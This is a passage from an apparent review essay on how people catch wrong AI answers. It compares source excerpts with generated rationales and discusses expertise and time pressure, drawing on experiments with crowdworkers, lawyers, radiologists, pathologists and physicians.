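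### Evidence one click away

Far more people looked at the evidence in *Show me the evidence*, where it appeared in boxes beside the AI's verdict. The 208 crowdworkers each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open either of the two documents behind each verdict, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three never opened any.

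All three groups had access to the documents. One also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw a rationale for how certain the AI was, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third saw no rationale, only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Rationale for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
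| No rationale | 72.8% | 35.5% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that rationales don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can easily reach the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Each group judged about 280 wrong verdicts, so the four-point difference between the group shown a rationale for the verdict and the group shown none could reflect a true increase of as much as 12 points, or no increase. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of bare wrong answers by less than five points, so the two results don't really conflict.

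The experiment also had no group without access to the documents, so it doesn't show that the documents protected anyone, although many participants said they used them to check the AI.

People did read less when they had a rationale. In the group without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Those who read less did not make measurably more mistakes, possibly because these rationales quoted the documents and showed readers which lines to compare. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

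### Excerpts that fit the wrong answer

In the studies so far, the source material mostly contradicted the wrong answers or at least failed to support them. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested highlighted and written explanations on mistakes that came from the text itself. Each of the 136 online participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, about short texts that stayed on the screen. The answers came from BERT, an older language model that answers by picking out words from the text, and the wrong ones were errors the model actually made.

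In one example, BERT was asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death and answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The text says that he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, but the title he received was Khagan. A sentence copied from the text to support BERT's answer would be authentic and relevant, and a hurried reader could easily take it as proof.

Each format had only about 15 participants. In the part of the experiment that used written explanations, people judged 120 answers in each format:

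| Shown with the answer and text | Judged correctly (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Sentences copied or paraphrased from the text | 81 |
| ChatGPT rationale | 81 |
| Explanation written by a person | 92 |
| Nothing | 87 |

These differences could be due to chance. Pafla and colleagues don't report results for wrong answers by format, but their overall results allow a rough estimate. Across the whole experiment, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers but caught only 283 of 544 wrong ones. The copied-sentence and ChatGPT groups each made 39 mistakes, and most of these were therefore probably wrong answers that people accepted. If mistakes on right answers were spread evenly across the formats, both groups caught around 40% of the wrong answers, and people with only the text caught around half.

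Participants trusted the copied sentences more than the ChatGPT rationales, but they judged no more answers correctly when shown the copied sentences. Scores also hardly differed between kinds of word highlighting, and were highest with the highlights that people had rated least helpful. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to score lower, partly because half of its answers were wrong.

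The groups are too small to prove that excerpts and rationales are equally risky here. But the result fits what happened to the physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer. The advantage of excerpts seems to shrink or vanish when the wrong answer came from the passage shown.

### Why the gap varies so much

The table puts the five experiments side by side. The figures in the first and last rows are derived or estimated.

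| Task | Could rationale readers check a source? | Wrong answers accepted with a rationale | Wrong answers accepted with source material instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on threatened animals (2026) | No | 59% | 19% (passages) |
| Wikipedia claims (2023) | No | 65% | 46% (passages, no AI verdict shown) |
| Two-option factual questions (2025) | No | 83% | 68% (links) |
| Fact-checkers' claims (2026) | Yes | 32% or 39% | 36% (documents) |
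| Short texts (2024) | Yes | About 60% | About 60% (copied sentences) |

Rationales did much worse than source material only where people had nothing to check the rationales against. Most professionals have the source document, so the large gaps in the first three rows probably overstate the danger of rationales for careful ones. The gaps may be about right for those who don't open the document.

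How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. Crowdworkers tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with computer code or no explanation. The paper suggests that the window was easier to use than the code. The experiments measured perceived accuracy, so they don't show how many claims people would have rejected. Motivation matters too. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while explaining their thinking to a researcher, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

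Access to source material doesn't seem to make a one-sided rationale harmless. When people who already had source material were also given such a rationale, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46% to 57% for the Wikipedia claims, from 68% to 77% for the two-option questions, from 36% to 39% for the fact-checkers' claims, and from roughly 50% to 60% for the short texts. Most of these differences are too uncertain to count for much alone, but all four are increases.

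**Whether the rationale argues for a verdict.** Irons and colleagues explain their result using older research on automation. Tools that gather information for people usually help, while tools that also recommend a decision tend to make people less alert to errors. In these experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers with two kinds of rationale that did more than argue for the AI's answer: the two-sided rationale from 2023 and the rationale for the AI's certainty. The certainty rationale's seven-point advantage over the rationale for the verdict wasn't statistically significant. So some of the harm probably comes from one-sided argument, which a model can be asked to avoid. But the two-sided version also made people worse at recognising right answers.

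Most of the experiments made people choose between two answers, or between correct and incorrect, but *Show me the evidence* asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers had first asked a few people whether each claim was true, and found that they read the documents and ignored the AI. The new question made people pay attention to the AI, but it also gave them an easy way to avoid committing to an answer. They declined to use 64% of the wrong verdicts, but also 27% of the right ones.

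That choice is closer to the lawyer's. After reading clause 14.2, she only has to decide whether to keep reading the contract, not declare the answer wrong. But she catches the error only if she keeps reading and finds Schedule 6, and no participant in the experiment had to do the extra research.

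## Whether expertise protects against a convincing wrong answer

All five direct comparisons of source material and rationales used crowdworkers or other members of the public. Professionals know more about the questions they ask, so they might catch errors that those participants missed. But expertise includes at least three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as a commercial lawyer's understanding of how termination clauses usually work. The second is knowledge of the document. A colleague who negotiated this contract knows that Schedule 6 limits clause 14.2. The third is knowledge of the AI's typical errors. Someone who has often used AI on long contracts may know that it tends to miss things near the end.

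### What each format asks of the reader

| What the reader knows | How it helps with a rationale | How it helps with an excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Spots claims and steps that don't hold in the field | Knows what else the text would have to settle, such as exceptions |
| The documents | Remembers that this contract does have a minimum term | Remembers that Schedule 6 limits clause 14.2 |
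| How the AI fails | Gives no credit for fluent writing | Suspects that the search missed a passage |

A reader can often judge a rationale from subject knowledge alone. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public photographs of moles with an AI diagnosis. The AI mistook one benign mole for a melanoma, and a language model told to explain that diagnosis wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A dermatologist knows that benign moles can be lopsided too, so the sentence doesn't establish that the mole is a melanoma. But the participants had just read a guide that lists asymmetry as a warning sign of melanoma, so the sentence would have looked like confirmation to them.

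With an excerpt, the reader has to judge whether the text settles the question. Subject knowledge helps the lawyer because she knows that contracts often limit a right in one place after granting it in another, so she has a reason to keep looking. But it might also mislead her. Thirty days' notice is a common term, so the wrong answer may seem more plausible to her than to someone who has never read a supply contract.

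### Journalists and crowdworkers checking the news

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items, saw an AI rating for each, and could then change their own. One group saw only the AI's rating, another also saw highlighted phrases and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and used explanations written by people, which they describe as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

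Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with the AI's help, and they gained most from the written explanations. Journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, and the format of the help made no measurable difference to them.

The second result doesn't establish that explanations leave experts unaffected. The journalists were already right about seven items in eight, so they had little room to improve. Only about ten of them saw the written explanations, and only two of the eight AI ratings were wrong, so there were only about 20 judgements for measuring how explanations affected journalists' ability to catch errors. If they had caught 14 of those 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The sample of 27 people was enough to show that journalists judge news better than crowdworkers because that gap was large.

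Journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did, but both groups became less accurate on the two stories the AI got wrong after seeing its ratings. A convincing wrong answer would be a harder test, because the researchers picked one clearly true story and one clearly false one for the AI to get wrong so that people could spot the mistakes more easily.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that media literacy protects people from blind trust. Among the journalists, those with higher literacy scores lost less accuracy on the mislabelled items. But these scores are self-ratings from a questionnaire, and crowdworkers rated themselves slightly higher than journalists did (5.73 against 5.67 out of 7), so the scores don't explain why the journalists did better at this task. The paper's discussion nonetheless describes the journalists as significantly more literate.

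### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier tests experience more directly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

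| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists, divided by experience, performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

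Every reader saw the same kind of display, a suggested category and a heat map they could turn off. These were close to bare answers, with no excerpt or written rationale, so the experiment measures the effect of experience, not format. It also can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI, and some of the twelve mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

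In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The median share they found of the cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The sample is small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the participants read mammograms professionally.

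Some studies have found that experience makes no difference, but they averaged over right and wrong AI answers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the benefit that 61 dermatologists got from explanations was unrelated to their experience (a correlation of −0.08). *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that trust and performance among 28 clinicians didn't depend on experience either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of seniority differed significantly when working alone, but not after seeing a model's suggested diagnoses. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. If most of the advice is right, juniors who follow it will score about as well as their seniors overall.

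### Does it help to know how AI fails?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, mentioned earlier, of 44 physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI. Their course had covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients and could use both conventional resources and ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors.

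Physicians offered error-free advice chose the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered advice with planted errors. The 76.1% covers all six patients, only three of whom had erroneous advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients with sound advice, they were right about 62% of the time on the other three. Some of them may not have seen the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

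The course didn't fully protect physicians against convincing wrong answers. It may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial offers no comparison with untrained physicians.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested giving physicians more specific information. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

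The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, though the trial can't separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure. A physician who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes still doesn't know which of six answers is wrong, and the traffic light gave them a hint. But that hint comes from other AI systems, not from anything the physician has learned to see, and it will fail if those systems make the same mistake.

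The benefit of knowing about AI may also be limited, because people defer to human advisers too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether it was attributed to a human expert or an AI.

### Do physicians resist a wrong rationale?

Xu and colleagues tested rationales on the public and physicians in a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The 623 members of the public sorted photographs into melanomas and benign moles. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs. Everyone saw an AI diagnosis with its confidence, and some also saw a generated rationale, a heat map or similar images.

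When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the diagnosis alone and by 21.1 points with a rationale. When it was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 and 13.4 points, respectively. Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever the format. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe concludes that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

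The figures don't show that expertise protects against a convincing wrong answer. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and a physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another gets the same score. Each physician saw about two or three wrong AI diagnoses. If their unaided accuracy on those cases matched their usual rate, all 153 physicians together had only about 44 right answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones, or about 11 in each format. The public was right 69.7% of the time without AI, so wrong AI answers could lower their accuracy much more.

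The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only about 33% of the time. So when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in at most about four cases in ten. Their three listed possibilities included the right answer about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's correct diagnosis as a possibility. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

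The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task offer a fairer comparison. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was right (confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points). This suggests that experience helps, but it doesn't show that students deferred more to the AI, because a student who missed every case the AI missed may not have known those diseases.

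Physicians seemed more vulnerable when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Among those given rationales, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in this order. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in physicians' resilience. It could be, but each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference comes to three or four people.

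One result does favour giving experts rationales. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had rationales (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). A physician who can better tell which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can choose which ones to check.

Training is less useful when it doesn't cover the point in dispute. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could have learned from the result of each treatment that all patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. They couldn't work out the answer from their medical knowledge, just as the lawyer can't work out what Schedule 6 says from knowing contract law.

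### Carrying results over from the public

Experts can catch more errors than the public without being any harder to persuade. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions wrong. Working alone, members of the public would get 30 of them right, and experts would get 70. After seeing the AI's answers, both groups keep 60% of their right answers, so RSR is 60% for each, and nobody who starts out wrong ends up right. The public catches 18 errors and loses 12 right answers, while experts catch 42 and lose 28.

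An error detection rate measured on the public is therefore probably too low for experts working in their own field. Wrong advice could do more or less harm to experts than to the public, because experts have more right answers to lose but may also be better at keeping them. The very experienced radiologists did better than the juniors when the suggestions were wrong, but without unaided readings it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from resisting the suggestions and how much from skill. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

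Studies of the public probably overstate the danger of rationales to experts when the flaw is something the expert's training covers, such as the meaning of a lopsided mole. They are a better guide when the flaw is a false statement about a document the expert hasn't read. They might even understate the danger there, because an expert knows what such documents usually contain and may find a typical-sounding claim easier to believe. Nobody has tested this directly.

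Studies of the public could overstate or understate how much excerpts help experts. Anyone can see that a passage about Scotland doesn't support an answer about Alberta, so the high detection rate in that experiment should hold for experts too. With a technical passage, laypeople may miss a mismatch that an expert would see at once, and their results would then understate the value of excerpts. But when the passage fits the wrong answer, as clause 14.2 does, reading it correctly won't help an expert catch the error.

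The ranking of source excerpts and generated rationales is the finding least certain to apply to experts. Xu and colleagues found that rationales made wrong answers more harmful for the public but found no such effect among physicians. However, the physicians started with so few correct answers for a wrong AI answer to overturn that the experiment could hardly have detected one.

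## How time pressure changes checking

A lawyer may know that contracts often limit a right in a later schedule, but she still needs time to look for the limit. Time pressure means having less time than a person would choose to spend, or paying a price for spending it. It can take several forms:

- A hard deadline stops the work at a fixed moment. If the lawyer's client is calling in ten minutes, she can't search 140 pages, whatever is at stake.
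- A heavy caseload lets her spend an hour on this contract, but that hour comes out of the time for her other contracts.
- A reward for speed, such as a bonus for finishing early, makes slow work expensive without forbidding it.

Most experiments use a countdown on each question, which is easier to set up than a caseload. Some give people more time than they would have at work, as the test of the court tool did.

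### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI answer against what they could gain, though not always consciously. A simple formula can illustrate their argument. A reader checks when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the verification cost. The formula and the numbers below are illustrative, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test them.

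Suppose the lawyer measures everything in minutes of ordinary working time. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the bare answer is wrong. Searching the contract would find 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer would be as bad for her as losing 600 minutes. The search is therefore worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 600 = 48 minutes to her. It takes 30 minutes, so she does it.

| What she sees | Possible check | *p* | *d* | Value of the check | Cost on a normal day | Cost near a deadline |
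|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Search the contract | 10% | 80% | 48 | 30 (she checks) | 60 (she doesn't) |
| Generated rationale | Search the contract | 5% | 80% | 24 | 30 (she doesn't) | 60 (she doesn't) |
| Source excerpt | Read the excerpt | 10% | 30% | 18 | 2 (she checks) | 4 (she checks) |

The rationale lowers *p* by reassuring the expert, and the excerpt lowers *c* by giving her a much quicker way to check. The deadline raises *c* because each minute is now worth twice as much to her, even though the search takes no longer.

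In this example, the excerpt is worth reading even near the deadline, but reading it finds only 30% of errors. Her next step depends on how much it reassures her. If reading it never raises a false alarm, finding nothing wrong should lower her estimate of *p* from 10% to about 7%. A search that would find 80% of the remaining errors is then worth about 35 minutes, and on a normal day she should do it. But if clause 14.2 convinces her that the chance of an error is only 4%, the search is worth 19 minutes and she skips this more thorough check.

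A rationale can also lower *c* if the reader can check its steps against something on the screen, as the students could with the law-school admission questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested such explanations on 731 people recruited online, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was usually wrong for one maze in five. Some people also saw the suggested path highlighted, and it went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

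In the first of the five studies, the highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no measurable difference in smaller mazes, where people could find the exit themselves with less effort. In later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check, and also fell when a right answer paid more. These results fit the roles of *c* and *L* in the formula. However, anyone who follows a path through a wall will see the error, so *d* was close to 1, whereas the lawyer's rationale has no such visible flaw.

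### Seven minutes for each contract claim

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues set strict time limits for participants recruited online, who had a degree in administration and law and worked in legal functions. Each person judged up to six claims about non-disclosure agreements, deciding whether the agreement supported, contradicted or didn't mention the claim. They had three minutes to answer a question showing they had looked at the agreement, then seven minutes to judge the claim.

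The AI was Flan-T5-3B, which the researchers had trained further for this task. It is a much smaller and older language model than those behind current chatbots. It was wrong on about 11% of the test claims. Participants could reveal its answer and its confidence after a short delay. The task had five versions, with 35 to 40 participants in each.

| Available besides the model's answer and confidence | Participants right when the model was right | Participants right when the model was wrong |
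|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| An assigned role, a past record and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| All of those, plus feedback after each claim | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| All of those, plus word highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Role, record, option and feedback, plus influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Highlights did not help participants catch the model's errors. In the fairest comparison, between the third and fourth rows, the share of answers participants got right when the model was wrong fell from 26.9% to 14.8%. But those percentages would match 7 right answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so the drop may be a difference of only three answers.

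The last column is also stricter than an error detection rate, because with three possible verdicts someone can reject the model's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. When participants and the model were both wrong, their answers matched at least 80% of the time, so the error detection rate in the first row could be anywhere from 28% to about 42%.

The shared mistakes may not all have been overreliance. In the first three versions, participants revealed the model's answer for an average of only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six claims, so some may have reached the same wrong answer without seeing the model's.

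Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. In a smaller second experiment, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave 43 people only claims that the model had got wrong according to the dataset's official answers, and warned them that the AI had probably made mistakes. Participants still scored just 34.2% on F1, an accuracy measure where 100% is perfect, but five of them objected to the feedback on their answers.

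One of the researchers then rechecked 29 judgements on which participants had commented on the highlights. In 11 of them, the researcher agreed with the participant's reasoning and changed the official answer. Participants' score on the 29 rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The model's score rose from 0% to 27.3%, so it had been right on some of its supposed errors.

This recheck probably favours the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after reading their reasoning and agreeing with it. It covers only the second experiment, but the main experiment used the same dataset, and wrong official answers are likely to turn up among claims where a fairly accurate model disagrees with them. The 28% is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

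Every participant had seven minutes per claim, so the experiment can't show how the time limit affected checking. Participants took 212 seconds per claim on average, about half the limit, so many may not have felt rushed. In a small earlier trial, five people judged two claims without the AI. All five were right about the short agreement, and four were right about the long one. The researchers took this as a reason to impose a limit, since people who could already do the task would gain little from the AI. But the trial didn't use claims chosen because the model had failed on them, so its results can't serve as a baseline for the 28%.

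The experiment also provides little evidence about source excerpts, because its highlights marked the 5%, 10% or 20% of words that mattered most to the model's prediction, and nobody had selected them as evidence for an answer. In the second experiment, participants said that highlights often helped them find the relevant part of an agreement even when the model's answer was wrong, so highlights like these can make checking easier without making errors more obvious.

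### Putting a clock on the screen

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied the time pressure. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It always gave a short reason that people could check against the rules.

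In the larger of two experiments, 316 people treated as many alien patients as they could in 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one recommending 60 seconds per patient. They could spend longer than 60 seconds on a patient, but that left less time for the others, much as it would with a caseload.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown first: overreliance | 41% | 59% |
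| AI's answer shown first: seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| AI's answer shown first: accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Person answers first: overreliance | 36% | 44% |
| Person answers first: seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |
| Person answers first: accuracy | 79% | 76% |

(Overreliance here includes accepting a second-best medicine, which earned half credit in the accuracy score.)

When the AI's answer came first, timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only three. People also worked almost twice as fast, so a manager who tracked speed and accuracy would probably think the timers were worthwhile and could easily miss the additional wrong answers people accepted.

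The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Overreliance did not rise significantly, possibly because people kept working at the faster pace after the timers were switched off. If professionals do the same, a busy week could change how they check answers in a quieter week afterward, but twenty minutes of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

Haduong and Smith (2024) tested a reward for speed in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In the study, 302 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI verdict that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, one also saw word highlights, and one also saw a generated rationale. Everyone earned 50 cents per right answer, but on a third of the reviews they were paid only if they answered within 30 seconds.

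Without time pressure, rationales improved both RAIR and RSR. Under time pressure, that benefit disappeared, and both measures also fell for people who saw highlights. People who saw only the verdict resisted wrong advice less under pressure, but their RAIR barely changed. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

Haduong and Smith likewise attribute the worse results to people relying more on the AI. That could explain the fall in RSR, but people who relied more on the AI should also have taken more of its good advice, which would have raised RAIR. More likely, some people deferred to the AI while others rushed past its advice and kept their first answer. The regression also can't isolate the size of the time-pressure effect, because its single coefficient for pressure also covers reviews where a wrong answer cost people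 80 cents.

When threatened with losing money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the formula, *L* went up but *d* was very low. People working alone judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, and nothing in a review proves that it is genuine. ChatGPT would also have written a rationale for either verdict. Extra time would help the lawyer more, because her contract contains the answer.

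Time pressure may push people towards whichever answer they already have. When the AI's answer comes first, accepting it is the quickest option, which fits the jump in overreliance among the puzzle solvers. When people answer first, keeping their own answer is often quicker. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people usually relied less on the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it. The fall in RSR among the hotel-review judges doesn't fit, so this tendency is at best part of the explanation.

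People follow wrong advice even without a time limit. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the researchers had secretly programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in a second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Right advice partly offset the harm from the time limit, but wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the limit. In a third experiment, wrong advice still lowered accuracy when participants received rewards and feedback.

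### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure on 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

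An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched from a right estimate to a wrong one on the AI's side of that threshold equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each.

However, the experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's when there was a countdown. On a scale where 0 means keeping the earlier estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same data, reports that the experts were almost equally confident in the two conditions (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5).

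*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, suggests that time pressure made the mistakes worse. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with a countdown, compared with 19.4 points in the 19 cases without one. But the estimates varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance.

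The rate of 19 in 280, or about 7%, is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the 280 assessments include those where the AI was right and those where the expert had started out wrong. When the AI was wrong, the experts must have given up more than 7% of their right estimates. On the other hand, some might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI, and no group repeated the task alone to show how often that happens.

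AI support reduced the average error but helped less around the threshold. Across both conditions, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Those switches would matter more than the average error to a pathologist deciding whether a sample is good enough for the DNA test.

The screen showed the AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and some example images, but no source excerpt or written rationale, so the results aren't evidence for either format. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists in practice feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

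### Asking the chatbot before reading

A professional short of time may ask the AI first and open the documents later, if at all. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 people recruited online. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes to read up to seven documents about a polluted town and write an essay on whether the council should accept the polluter's offer. A chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

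| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot at the start | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot at the end | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but those who began by working alone did best when given 30. This overall reversal is statistically significant. With 10 minutes, early access was clearly better than late access, but not clearly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between individual groups is significant.

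The researchers did not plant any errors, and in their testing they never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document. The essay scores therefore don't show how well people catch wrong answers, but some other measures are relevant. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout could summarise fewer documents from memory than people without it (2.03 against 2.99). They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer documents (34.0% against 44.3%).

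A lawyer who starts with the AI to save time may save it partly by not learning what the documents say, and that knowledge would help her notice a false statement about them. Any later check then has to start from scratch, which makes it slower and more likely to miss something.

### Would a deadline favour excerpts or rationales?

No published experiment seems to have compared source excerpts with generated rationales while also varying the deadline. The hotel-review experiment comes closest, but it had no excerpts. For now, any answer has to come from combining experiments on format with experiments on time pressure.

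Excerpts generally take longer to use than rationales. The ten Wikipedia paragraphs took more than twice as long per claim as a rationale, so a time limit just long enough for rationales would have stopped most readers of the paragraphs before they finished. Time limits put shorter excerpts at less of a disadvantage, since the three passages about threatened animals took only about 30% longer per correct judgement than rationales.

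Mild pressure might therefore increase the value of a short excerpt. It would discourage people from searching the whole document but leave them time to read a sentence or two. They could still catch an answer that contradicts the passage, such as Alberta in place of Scotland. They would be less likely to catch an error like the lawyer's, because the search that would have found Schedule 6 is the first step they would skip.

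Under severe time pressure, people may stop reading excerpts too. They can't use an unread excerpt to catch an error, but its presence may still reassure them, as even random citations reassured people in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. A rationale might do more harm, since a hurried reader can take in a confident sentence at a glance. This is a guess, though, and the two formats could just as well be equally useless under severe pressure.

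With a caseload, the reader also has to decide which answers to spend time on. Suppose the lawyer has an hour to check twenty AI answers, each about a different contract and each with an excerpt that takes two minutes to read. Reading every excerpt would take 40 minutes, and the remaining 20 wouldn't be enough to search even one contract. She might do better to skip the excerpts for routine questions and search one or two contracts where a mistake would be expensive. An experiment that sets a separate time limit for each question can't show how well people make that choice.

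## How the length of the material changes checking

The lawyer with twenty contracts and an hour to check them runs out of time mainly because contracts are long. Length can mean four different things here, though, and each affects checking in its own way:

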